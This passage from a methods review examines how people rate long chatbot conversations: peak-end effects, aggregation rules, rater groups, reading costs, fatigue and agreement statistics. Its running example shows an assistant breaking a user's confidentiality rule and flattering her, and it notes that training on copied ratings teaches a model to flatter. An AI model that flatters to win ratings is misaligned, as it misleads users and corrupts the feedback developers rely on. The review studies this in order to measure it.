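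The researchers explain this with the peak-and-end pattern. People's memory of an episode depends mainly on its most intense and final moments, and its length has little effect (duration neglect). In an earlier study of colonoscopy patients, the worst and final moments predicted how patients later judged the procedure, while its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, made no significant difference.

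People judging someone else's experience show the same pattern, which matters for reader ratings. In another experiment, participants saw lists of discomfort scores that another person had supposedly reported every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort. The worst and final scores together accounted for 94% of the variation in such judgments.

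These findings have held up well. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022) and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of an episode's duration or beginning.

It is less clear how the pattern applies to conversations. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes an experiment in which people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Their feelings during the last session closely matched their judgment of the whole relationship if they believed the meeting was over, but not if they expected to meet again. The last session seems to have mattered because people believed it was the end, so a paid rater who will never see the chatbot again might give the last exchange more weight than a regular user who will be back tomorrow.

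The "peak" is also harder to identify in a chat than in cold water. In cold water it is the moment of worst pain, but a conversation can have a very good moment as well as a very bad one, and a user might remember either. None of the chatbot studies above tested the worst-and-last average against users' ratings, so a developer should treat it as a hypothesis. It suggests a risk that the compliment and polished closing statement at the end of the woman's interview rehearsal will lift her rating, even though the assistant broke her rule about the hospital project eleven exchanges earlier.

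### Readers and participants

How well averaged turn scores match an overall rating also depends on who gives the overall rating. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) studied spoken conversations between Amazon's Alexa and ordinary users, who could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. An annotator later read each transcript, marked every reply as appropriate or not, and gave an overall rating. The share of appropriate replies correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' overall ratings, but only at 0.16 with the users' ratings.

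The comparison favors the first figure because the annotators had just marked the replies in the conversations they were rating. The researchers also point out that annotators could reread the transcript, whereas users had only heard the conversation and may have forgotten parts of it. The transcript leaves out the tone of voice that users reacted to.

The main problem was probably the annotators' marks rather than the averaging. The researchers also used software to estimate from each user's voice and words how positive each message was. Averaged in the same way over the same conversations, these estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings. The annotators' marks seem to have missed much of what users cared about, and a different rule for combining them could not have supplied it. The same researchers' written dataset, ConTurE, has no ratings from participants, so it cannot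 be used to check whether typed conversations have the same gap.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

For safety, the lowest turn score is the natural choice for the conversation's score, provided a second person confirms each low score before it counts. Because an assistant has more chances to fail in a longer conversation, the developer should compare assistants on conversations of similar length and also report the number of failures per hundred replies.

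Asking participants for a final rating is a better way to measure satisfaction than calculating one from turn scores. If only turn scores exist, their mean is a reasonable start, and a developer can compare it with a small set of participants' final ratings before weighting turns by their position.

The majority rule is mainly useful for comparing two models. It enlarges a clear lead but can also reverse a slight one. In Smith and colleagues' size comparison, workers preferred the larger chatbot's reply in 52% of turns after the first, but that chatbot won only 49% of conversations, a difference well within the margin of error.

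Developers who have a score for each reply should keep the scores separate for training, because combining them by any of these rules loses the information about which reply to change.

### From one final score back to the replies

Developers often have the opposite problem, where they have a final rating but no turn scores. If the woman gives her rehearsal a 2, the rating doesn't show whether she minded the contradiction about travel, the hospital project or something else. The simplest solution is to copy the 2 to all 40 replies, but this marks many good replies as poor. If she gives the rehearsal a 5, copying also gives a 5 to the reply that broke her rule.

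A conversation's final rating becomes a weaker signal of any one reply's quality as the conversation gets longer. If the rating is the mean of n reply scores that vary equally and independently, its correlation with any one reply's score is 1/√n, which is 0.41 for six replies, 0.22 for twenty and 0.16 for forty. In a 2019 study, Ghazarian and colleagues copied each conversation's rating to its replies, about six per conversation, and found a correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings of those replies. This is higher than 0.41, probably because replies in the same conversation tend to resemble one another. The researchers considered the copied ratings good enough to train a model on, since no dataset of engagement scores for single replies existed.

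With enough conversations, some of these errors cancel out, because a kind of reply that usually spoils conversations will appear more often in those with low ratings. But more conversations don't help with a fault that users like. If flattery raises the final rating, a model trained on copies of that rating learns to flatter.

The user's next message can help locate a problem. In the Alexa study, Ghazarian and colleagues trained a model to score a reply by predicting how positive the user's next message would be and whether the user would end the conversation. The training needed no human marks on the replies. The model's scores correlated at 0.22 with annotators' marks on ordinary users' conversations and at 0.30 with those on the written ones. A model trained on human marks did somewhat better on the ordinary users' conversations (0.29) but showed almost no correlation on the written ones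 (−0.01). Even the higher correlations are weak, and the method needs care with text, where software may classify a plain "no" in answer to a question as a complaint. It would also miss the mention of the hospital project if the woman didn't notice it herself.

Lang and colleagues proposed a more direct approach, which is to compare finished conversations that share a beginning. A developer could keep the first 28 exchanges of the rehearsal, continue once with the reply that mentions the hospital project and once with a reply that doesn't, and have people compare the two conversations. Any difference must come from that reply or what followed it. Chance differences in what followed could still decide a single comparison, so the developer would need several continuations of each version, and someone would have to hold and read all of those conversations.

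## Choosing raters and budgeting their hours

After deciding what to score, a developer has to choose who will read the conversations. The rater could be the person who held the conversation, a crowdworker, a student, one of the developer's employees or a specialist such as a doctor. These raters notice different things and cost different amounts, and reading long conversations can cost enough to make some study designs unaffordable.

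### Four groups rate the same conversations

In their study of evaluator groups, Finch and colleagues reused the 400 conversations from ABC-Eval. Forty-six students had talked with the four chatbots and rated their own conversations. Three groups of readers then rated the transcripts: 32 crowdworkers from the company SurgeHQ, eight other students from the same university, and three developers who had worked on a different chatbot. Every group had the same instructions, rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, and compared pairs of conversations on those qualities.

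The participants and the crowdworkers agreed little about individual conversations, with an agreement of 0.23 on overall quality. But the crowdworkers agreed with one another at only 0.29, so comparing across groups added little disagreement.

A developer usually cares more about which chatbot is better than about any one conversation. Finch and colleagues therefore calculated an effect size for each pair of chatbots and compared it across groups of raters. For ratings, the effect size is the gap between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. With 1-to-5 ratings, the effect sizes from participants, students and crowdworkers rarely differed by more than 0.2, which would matter little in practice. Effect sizes from pairwise choices varied more. Some of the extra variation may be chance, because most groups judged about half as many pairs as single conversations, but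 Finch and colleagues recommend ratings for their stability across groups. Smith and colleagues had found final ratings the least repeatable from one block of work to the next. The two results are compatible because noise between blocks averages out over hundreds of ratings, while a lasting difference between groups does not.

The developers' ratings put the chatbots much further apart than the other groups' ratings did. Their average effect size was 1.10 for grammar, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 in the other groups, and 0.73 for informativeness, compared with 0.19 to 0.27. Three developers are too few to show whether expertise or personal habit explains the difference. Still, Finch and colleagues advise against using chatbot developers to find out what ordinary people think of a chatbot. That advice applies to any team that plans to save money by rating its own assistant's transcripts.

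Readers were also hard to find. Although 46 students had signed up to chat, several attempts to recruit students as readers drew little interest, probably because talking to a chatbot is more fun than reading someone else's conversation with one. Even over several months, the eight students rated only 228 of the 400 conversations, and the developers rated 177. Finding readers for transcripts of 50 exchanges would presumably be even harder.

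### What participants notice and what they like

Participants can judge a conversation by what they wanted from it, which outside readers have to guess. Lubrano and colleagues had three annotators read seven AttuneBench conversations and predict which of two replies the participant had preferred. The best annotator was right 72% of the time and the weakest 50%, which is chance level. Seven conversations are too few to prove much, but the result fits the Alexa study, where annotators' marks were barely related to users' own ratings.

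People who read a conversation may notice contradictions better than people who took part in it. In Finch and colleagues' study, crowdworkers and participants both rated all 400 conversations for consistency. The average effect size between chatbots was 0.39 for the crowdworkers and 0.13 for the participants, and with about 100 conversations per chatbot, chance alone would produce about 0.11. The ABC-Eval marks for self-contradiction had separated five of the six pairs of chatbots, so the participants seem to have largely missed a real difference. In pairwise choices, however, the participants did about as well as the readers, perhaps because comparing two conversations made them look back.

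The two groups of non-developer readers also gave the most similar results on consistency and informativeness. Finch and colleagues suggest that outsiders judge such factual qualities better because they are less influenced by their own experience of the conversation.

The same influence is why there is a worry that people reward flattery when they judge replies to their own prompts. A worker who has just described a plan or pasted in a draft may enjoy a reply that praises it more than one that finds fault. In the interview rehearsal, the woman may welcome the compliments that begin around exchange 25, while a reader would be more likely to notice that a sceptical interviewer shouldn't be giving them.

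Finch and colleagues' result supports this worry only indirectly, because overlooking a contradiction is different from rewarding flattery. To test whether participants reward flattery, a developer can have readers rate a sample of the participants' conversations. If participants give higher scores than readers mainly where the assistant agreed with or praised them, the developer has reason to suspect flattery. The readers' scores may also be wrong, since some praise is deserved and a reader may not know enough to tell. The safest approach is to ask participants whether they got what they wanted and to ask readers whether the assistant contradicted itself or failed to follow instructions.

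### Employees, contractors and specialists

How closely the developer works with the raters can also affect how the same task turns out. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. Seven were employees who were paid by the hour and could message the researchers directly. Another 40 worked through an outside company, were paid for each accepted conversation, and communicated with the researchers only through a company representative. Both groups wrote test conversations with an assistant that answers from retrieved documents. They asked it questions, checked the documents and corrected its replies.

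In the pilot, employees and contractors produced similar conversations of about four exchanges. After the researchers told both groups to make the conversations harder, the employees' grew to an average of 7.6 exchanges, with seven corrected replies, while the contractors' stayed at 4.2, with three. These figures exclude the 309 of 800 contractor conversations that the outside company had already rejected. When the employees later reviewed conversations from both groups, they accepted 87% of their own group's and 69% of the contractors', though they may have been more lenient with their own.

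Rosenthal and colleagues emphasize the direct feedback the employees received but acknowledge that pay may have mattered too. A contractor paid per conversation earns less per hour by adding exchanges, while an hourly employee does not. The employees were also more experienced, so the study cannot separate the effects of feedback, pay and experience.

Rosenthal and colleagues recommend that the contractors create conversations, which they do faster and with more variety, and that the employees review them. The same division would suit a developer who needs both participants and readers. A large outside group could hold the conversations and give final ratings, and a small trained group could read the transcripts.

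Specialists are necessary when judging a reply takes knowledge that most people lack, as with the dangerous medical advice in the twenty-reply example. But a general reader can see that an assistant has forgotten an instruction, and having a doctor read 49 ordinary exchanges to reach one medical claim wastes expensive hours. The general reader could read the whole conversation and pass on only the medical passages, along with any earlier messages they depend on. The doctor's verdict would still be one opinion, since clinicians can disagree. Specialists also don't simply replace other raters. Rosenthal and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts and a more varied group disagreed about what was safe, apparently because the experts knew institutional policies and the others had a wider range of backgrounds.

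### What the reading costs

Suppose a conversation has n exchanges of w words each. A rater who goes through it once reads nw words, whether they give one score at the end or score each reply along the way. A developer might instead send each reply to a fresh rater, so that no one's judgment of one reply affects the next. If each rater needs the full history, the first reads one exchange, the second reads two and the last reads all n. Together they read

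w(1 + 2 + … + n) = wn(n + 1)/2

words. The table assumes 250 words per exchange and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Exchanges | One rater, one pass | One rater comparing two conversations | A fresh rater for every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 20 | 21 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 50 | 52 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes | 22 hours |

Lengthening conversations from 5 exchanges to 50 multiplies the cost of a single pass by 10 and the cost of fresh raters by 85. For 100 conversations of 50 exchanges, with three judgments of everything and pay of $20 an hour, one-pass reading would take about 260 hours and cost $5,200, while fresh raters would take more than 6,600 hours and cost about $133,000. Fresh raters would cost only about $1,600 if the conversations had 5 exchanges each, so a method that works well in a small study can become unaffordable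 when the conversations get longer.

A developer could have fresh raters judge only a sample of replies. Judging five random replies from a 50-exchange conversation would take about 2.2 hours of reading on average, compared with 22 hours for all 50. Five replies per conversation are enough to estimate average quality over many conversations, but if a conversation contains a single dangerous reply, the sample will not include it nine times out of ten.

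These figures cover only reading, and judging takes additional time. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) paid crowdworkers $0.40 per task. Pay averaged $14 an hour, which implies about 100 seconds per task, but even the full dialogues had only about 150 words, which take less than 40 seconds to read. The IBM employees also had to check documents and correct replies, so they needed 30 to 45 minutes to review one conversation, although most conversations had fewer than ten exchanges. A developer should therefore time a few raters on real transcripts before setting a budget.

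### Thirty-two answers per exchange

Detailed questions add up quickly. AttuneBench required at least 32 answers and a written reply for each exchange. Its 11 participants answered at least ten yes-or-no questions twice, once for what the model had done and once for what they would have liked it to do, which made at least 20 answers. They also compared the three versions of the reply in pairs and answered four questions about each pair, which added another 12.

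For a conversation of six exchanges, the median length, this comes to 192 answers. A conversation of 50 exchanges would need 1,600 answers and 50 written replies. Lubrano and colleagues tried to reduce the work by having a language model suggest which of 36 possible questions applied to each exchange, but participants still had to answer ten.

The researchers expected each conversation, with its questions, to take 30 to 90 minutes, so all 200 would have taken 100 to 300 hours. They paid $20 an hour, which would come to $2,000 to $6,000, plus a $50 bonus for every ten accepted conversations. At the same pace per exchange, one 50-exchange conversation would take 4 to 12.5 hours. Participants had to finish each conversation and its questions in one session so that their feelings were still fresh when they answered, so they could not spread the work over several days.

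The longest conversation had 11 exchanges. Lubrano and colleagues attribute the short conversations to the labelling, which is plausible because each extra message added several minutes of work. But no comparison group chatted without labelling, and the bonus gave participants another reason to stop early, since ten short conversations earned the same $50 as ten long ones. The work may also have affected who contributed, as three of the 11 participants supplied 128 of the conversations.

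A developer could remove the incentive to stop early by asking for the same amount of labelling however long the conversation is. For example, once the conversation ends, participants could answer questions about five exchanges chosen at random. The developer would have fewer labels per conversation, but more of them would come from long conversations.

### Do raters get worse as they go on?

Most of the direct evidence about tired or drifting raters comes from short items such as tweets and single sentences. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students in South Africa labeled the sentiment of Setswana tweets in seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

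Faster answers and long runs of the same answer are two usual signs of a tired respondent in long questionnaires. The students' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to as high as 1.9, most consistently for two of the students. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to less than 9. But they sped up most while agreement was still high, and they labelled the tweets they disagreed about no faster than the others. A developer who looks only for fast raters could therefore miss the problem.

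The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. But the later batches also took more days and ran into tests and deadlines, so tiredness and academic pressure increased along with the gaps in time. The students were supposed to work independently, but three people who label the same tweet in the same minute may be in the same room, and near-perfect agreement could also result from them sometimes conferring.

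Hidden repeats, where a rater unknowingly labels the same item twice, are a better test of whether an individual's standards change. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items a second time. One kept 61 of the labels and the other kept 67. The second annotator also called more of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the second batch than in the first (10.0% compared with 5.6%). This annotator labelled the two batches on different days, and the rate stayed flat within each one. Tiredness would more likely change the rate within a session, so the annotator's standard probably shifted between sessions.

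Raters can improve during a session. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) studied workers who had scored 100 translations in a row. They predicted each score from the translation's average score across at least 15 workers and the score the same worker gave the previous translation. The previous score should have had no influence, but a high score tended to raise the next one. Among reliable workers, the coefficient for this effect was 0.044 in the first third of the task, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. The researchers think the workers were still getting used to the scale early on. Among workers whose scores failed the quality checks, the effect was several times larger and did not shrink.

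The effect is small for any one score, but it doesn't necessarily disappear when more people rate the same item. When 15 workers saw the translations in the same order, translations that followed a good one still scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on average than translations that followed a poor one. In two tasks with yes-or-no labels, the effect was reversed, and workers were less likely to give the same label twice in a row. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a different random order so that these errors cancel out.

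The order of questions can also affect raters' answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. Anyone who asks several questions about each reply should expect similar effects and either keep the order the same for both assistants or randomize it.

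There is less evidence on fatigue from labelling conversations. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. A tool designed for the task made the work feel less demanding than a spreadsheet did, but not noticeably faster to complete. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites research linking fatigue to poorer attention and vigilance, though not specifically in people who read transcripts.

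Raters have to read a long transcript in order, whereas a developer can shuffle tweets so that a tired rater's mistakes fall on all kinds of tweets alike. If raters become less attentive as they read, they will miss the most problems in the late exchanges, where OpenAI said its safeguards became less reliable. An assistant that gets worse during a conversation could then appear to stay the same. Sequence effects are also harder to remove from transcripts. Everyone who scores the replies in one pass sees them in the same order, so adding raters would not cancel the error.

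No experiment described here measured either effect in long transcripts, so this is an inference from shorter tasks. A developer could test it by giving some late replies to fresh raters, with the full history, and comparing their scores with those of raters who had also scored every earlier reply. The fresh raters would read the history too, so the comparison would mainly show the effects of continuous scoring. To check whether raters tire as they read, the developer could plant a known fault early in some transcripts and late in others, then compare how often raters find it.

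### Breaks, caps and pay

The one-hour figure suggests a limit for each session, although none of these studies compared raters with and without breaks. Reading a 50-exchange conversation takes 52 minutes by the earlier estimate, so a rater would reach the limit at about the time they had to give a score. Comparing two such conversations would take more than one session, and the rater would only partly remember the first after reading the second, so the developer should at least reverse the order for half of the raters. Having raters write brief notes after each conversation might also help, though none of these studies tested this.

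Siro and her colleagues limited each worker to ten tasks per batch to keep workers from learning too much from the task, but they did not compare this with having no limit. A cap means recruiting and training more people, which could make scores less consistent if the instructions are hard to learn. In Mathur and colleagues' study, the reliable workers did best in the last third of the task, which is a reason not to set the cap too low.

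Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all raters finish a batch within the same short period and watching for runs of identical labels. Both measures take little effort. When comparing two assistants, mixing their conversations in every session is even more important. If a rater becomes stricter one day, both assistants' scores then drop by about the same amount, so the comparison remains valid even though the averages have changed.

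Hidden repeats are less practical with transcripts, because rereading a 50-exchange conversation takes another 52 minutes and the rater will probably recognise it. Repeating a short excerpt a few days later would take less time, but would test only how consistently the rater judges short excerpts.

Paying a flat fee per transcript rewards skimming, because a rater who reads twice as fast earns twice as much per hour. It also makes the longest conversations the worst paid. Paying by time removes both problems but gives raters no reason to concentrate, so the developer still needs checks. The IBM study is consistent with this advice but doesn't establish it, because its two groups also differed in other ways. In the survey, one of the hourly employees complained of "Way too much reading and re-reading", and none of the contractors did. That complaint may be a good sign, since the job depends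 on careful reading.

Siro and her colleagues checked attention by having workers count the messages and name the last film mentioned in the reply they were judging. They rejected 10% of the tasks and collected new labels. For a long transcript, a useful check would ask about something from the middle, since a rater could answer a question about the last reply without reading the rest. It should also ask about a detail that doesn't affect the rating. Asking which project the woman wanted to keep confidential would show that the rater had read exchange 2, but it would also reveal what to look for in exchange 29.

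### Showing raters less of the conversation

Showing raters only part of each conversation would save the most time. Siro and colleagues tested this on 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. Three crowdworkers judged each recommendation's relevance to the request, and three judged the usefulness of the reply after also seeing the user's next message. Some workers saw none of the earlier conversation, while others saw three or seven earlier messages. Three other versions replaced the earlier conversation with the user's first request, a summary by the language model GPT-4, or GPT-4's one-sentence statement of what the user wanted. The table gives the agreement between workers.

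| Context shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 statement of the user's wish | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers gave higher ratings when they saw none of the conversation history. If they didn't know what the user had asked for, they couldn't see anything wrong with a recommendation, so they gave it the benefit of the doubt. This should happen even more often in long conversations.

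Seeing more of the conversation history helped workers agree about relevance but not about usefulness. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement on usefulness to cases where the history conflicted with the user's next message. For example, a user might have already seen the recommended film but then say they would watch it. Workers who saw only part of the conversation were less likely to notice the conflict, so they found it easier to agree.

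High agreement among workers doesn't mean that a shortened history is good enough. Workers who rated usefulness without any history agreed reasonably well with each other, as did workers who saw seven earlier messages, but the two groups' labels matched only 15% of the time. Random labels on a three-point scale would match about a third of the time. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they could not tell which group's labels were right.

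Showing the first request produced the highest agreement and required very little reading. But this method suits these dialogues unusually well, because the person looking for a film generally wanted the same thing throughout, and the whole dialogue was shorter than a single exchange in the reading-cost table. In a long conversation, users change their minds and add instructions.

A developer could extend the idea by showing each rater the user's standing instructions as well as the last few exchanges. In the rehearsal, those instructions are all in exchanges 1 and 2. For each reply in a 50-exchange conversation, a fresh rater would read the first two exchanges, the three before the reply, and the exchange containing it. The reading would take about 5 hours in total instead of 22. The raters could catch the broken rule about the hospital project and the change of role, but they would still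 miss the contradiction about travel, because the rater judging exchange 22 would not see exchange 9.

A summary could include the remark about travel, but the remark looks unimportant until the assistant contradicts it, so someone summarising the first 21 exchanges would have little reason to keep it. GPT-4 also had trouble summarising much shorter dialogues. The researchers discarded and regenerated 15 summaries that left out more than a third of the films, and reported that the model sometimes confused the order of events. Workers complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions, which would matter a great deal in conversations about distress.

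Newer models write better summaries, and a developer could ask one to find the earlier messages that bear on a reply. But then the model does the hardest part of the judging, and the human rater will tend to miss whatever the model misses. Quoting the earlier messages word for word and linking to the full transcript would at least let the rater check the model's work. To measure what gets lost, the developer needs some raters to read a sample of conversations in full and count the faults that raters with the shortened version did not report.

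## Measuring whether raters agree, and how many are needed

Two people who read the same 40-exchange conversation may give it a 2 and a 4. If this happens often, one person's score is weak evidence about any single conversation, and the developer needs more raters or a better question. Researchers measure agreement with several coefficients, and the same ratings can show good agreement on one and poor agreement on another.

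### What the coefficients measure

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Its weakness is that inattentive raters also agree some of the time. If both call nearly every reply acceptable, they will agree on nearly every reply, whether or not they read the replies.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

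Suppose two raters agree on 74% of replies, and each calls 30% of replies undesirable. By chance, both would say "undesirable" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of replies and "desirable" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38. With the same 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each rater called half the replies undesirable, and slightly below zero if each called only 15% undesirable.

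Converting raw agreement to kappa matters for figures such as those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Clinicians judged whether model responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. These are raw percentages, and the announcement doesn't give the share of responses that clinicians called undesirable, which is needed to convert them to kappa. If that share was 30%, the kappas would range from 0.31 to 0.45.

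Kappa can also be very low when raters judge most items favorably. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged how natural 421 user messages sounded. The majority called 82.1% of the messages natural, yet kappa was only 0.057. One annotator called 11.9% of messages natural, while another called 100% natural. A rater who gives every item the same label always has a kappa of 0 with everyone else, because observed and chance agreement are equal. So a low kappa may reflect differences in how raters use the labels as much as disagreement about particular messages.

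Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more, by averaging agreement over all pairs of ratings and estimating chance from the pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that raters show with the disagreement expected if their ratings were shuffled:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, which is useful when no rater has time to read every transcript. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappas can do this too, but ordinary kappas count both disagreements equally.

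Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures whether raters put items in the same order. If one rater gives three conversations 90, 80 and 70 and another gives them 60, 50 and 40, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give the same score. One version of the intraclass correlation counts that difference in harshness as disagreement, and it is only 0.18 in this example.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for real sessions between programmers and AI coding agents. Two of the researchers scored the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.757 but an intraclass correlation of 0.503. Part of the gap could be because one researcher scored more harshly than the other. The sessions were also mostly successful, with an average score of 78 across the full set of 100 sessions, and when conversations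 differ little in quality, ordinary differences between raters have a larger effect on the correlations.

Which measure of agreement matters depends on what the developer will do with the scores. If the same two people rate both versions of an assistant, the harsher rater lowers both averages, and the versions can still be compared. But if the developer sends every session that scores under 50 to an engineer for review, the harsher rater will flag many more sessions than the other rater.

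### One response, or the interaction so far

*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a study from Amazon, compared judging a single reply with judging a longer stretch of conversation. Eight people used the voice assistant Alexa for 30 tasks, such as playing music or cancelling an appointment. Annotators then listened to the recordings and gave a score from 1 to 5 at every turn. They scored only the latest response for half the tasks, and used an older method for the rest, scoring the interaction up to that point.

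Annotators' scores for single responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with one another. For scores of the interaction so far, agreement fell to 0.26, which the researchers present as the counterpart to the 0.94 without naming the coefficient again. A later version of the work, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), gives the lower figure as 0.20 and doesn't explain the change.

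The two figures come from different tasks and different annotators, three for each method. They also cover different numbers of turns, 950 for single responses and 700 for the interaction so far, because the researchers dropped turns where the users themselves had been unsure how to rate the interaction. Dropping them should have removed some of the hardest cases, so it probably doesn't explain the low agreement. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain it either, since three novices who rated single responses in a separate set of 400 turns still reached 0.75.

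A better explanation is that the annotators didn't know which stretch of conversation to judge. The older method requires them to rate unrelated requests separately, so they also had to mark where each new interaction began. Their kappa for marking these boundaries was 0.16. If one annotator thinks that a request to cancel an appointment starts a new interaction and another thinks that it continues the last one, they are scoring different stretches of the conversation. The older method was developed on conversations about a single subject, where this problem would rarely arise.

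The annotators' scores for the interaction so far also matched users' own satisfaction less closely. The correlation was 0.36 in the first version and 0.32 in the second, compared with 0.76 between average scores for single responses and users' satisfaction with those responses.

### How far the contrast generalises

Other studies don't consistently find that people agree about replies and disagree about conversations. For ConTurE, the set of written conversations, Ghazarian and colleagues had three crowdworkers say whether they disliked, somewhat liked or liked each chatbot reply. Alpha was only 0.31, even though they were judging single replies. Alexa's annotators had a definition for each score, such as 2 for an assistant that understood the request but did nothing to satisfy it. The crowdworkers were told to consider how relevant and interesting a reply was, which depends much more on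 personal taste.

Agreement on some turn-level labels is even lower. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), two people labelled messages between users and a chatbot. Alpha was 0.75 for how much vulnerability a user's message showed, but 0.15 for how strongly the chatbot hedged. Raters can agree almost perfectly when they judge whole conversations. For *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations whose tone changes over time, three annotators rated coherence across turns with an alpha of 0.964.

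Comparisons within one project are more informative because more conditions stay the same. Raters for *InterMT* agreed 82.8 to 86.3% of the time on its four questions about single turns and 80.6 to 83.7% on its five questions about whole conversations. The averages differ by less than three percentage points, but they aren't corrected for chance agreement, and the two sets of questions were different.

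The closest comparison is in *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors teach in harmful ways. Annotators checked both single-turn and multi-turn examples in three subjects and at three stages of review. Fleiss' kappa was lower for the multi-turn examples every time, but only by 0.03 to 0.06. *SafeTutors* suggests this is because annotators were unsure when a harm began, and whether an early message was part of it or a reasonable teaching step.

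The better-matched comparisons show a small loss of agreement, and the Alexa result seems to reflect a badly defined task more than the usual difficulty of judging conversations. However, none of these studies tested conversations of 40 or 50 exchanges, where raters have much more to forget.

These numbers also can't be ranked against each other. The 71 to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians isn't corrected for chance, and after correction it could be worse than ConTurE's 0.31. Even the same coefficient and questions can give different results on different conversations. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) compares ratings of the same seven qualities in two sets of conversations with systems that make recommendations. The average alpha was 0.436 for one set and 0.327 for the other. A developer therefore has to measure agreement again whenever the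 raters, the question or the conversations change.

### Why raters disagree

A developer can't tell from a low agreement coefficient what to fix. Raters may have missed evidence, given different weight to the same turns, understood the question differently or held different values. Each cause needs a different response, and adding raters is often not the best one.

Missed evidence is probably the most common problem in long transcripts. In the interview rehearsal, one reader remembers the rule about the hospital project and fails exchange 29, while another has forgotten it and passes the same exchange. If the second reader changes the score after seeing exchange 2 again, the two never disagreed about the standard. Asking raters to name the exchanges behind their score makes such cases easy to find. *InterMT* reports higher agreement when raters also wrote reasons, criticisms and suggested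 improvements, on the three questions for which it gives a comparison. The published figures show gains of 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although the paper's text claims 5 to 10. Finding evidence may be part of the reason, but writing an explanation could also make raters more careful.

Raters can notice the same faults and still score the whole conversation differently. One may think that breaking a promise of confidentiality ruins the rehearsal, while another sees one lapse among 40 useful replies. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found something similar among professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. The researchers suspect that some translators called an error minor where others called it major, and that neither was doing the job wrong. To find out whether raters are weighing faults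 differently, a developer can collect marks for specific faults as well as an overall score. If raters agree on the marks but not on the score, the developer needs to either state in the instructions how much each fault counts or calculate the score from the marks.

Vague criteria produce disagreement even about short replies. In *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants for cars, annotators agreed well on whether the assistant used the right honorifics and handled harmful questions properly. They agreed less on whether it had asked for clarification appropriately, since several responses could be acceptable. They also agreed less on whether it was concise, since they differed on how much information was too much. Splitting a broad question into narrower ones can help, as it did for ABC-Eval.

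The remaining disagreement is between people who have read the same messages and understood the same question but want different things from an assistant. One clinician might want it to give a crisis line immediately, and another might worry that doing so too early will end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that professional opinions differ. Stricter instructions could make the clinicians' labels match, but only by choosing one opinion over the other. It is better to keep the individual ratings and report that the experts were split, especially if the scores will be used to train a model.

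A developer can tell these causes apart by going through a few dozen disagreements with the raters. Baumann and colleagues discussed every session on which their scores differed by more than 20 points, but they calculated agreement from the scores they had given independently before any discussion. People who talk through a case may settle on an answer out of politeness, so agreement measured after discussion is a poor guide to how the next rater will score.

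### How many raters one conversation needs

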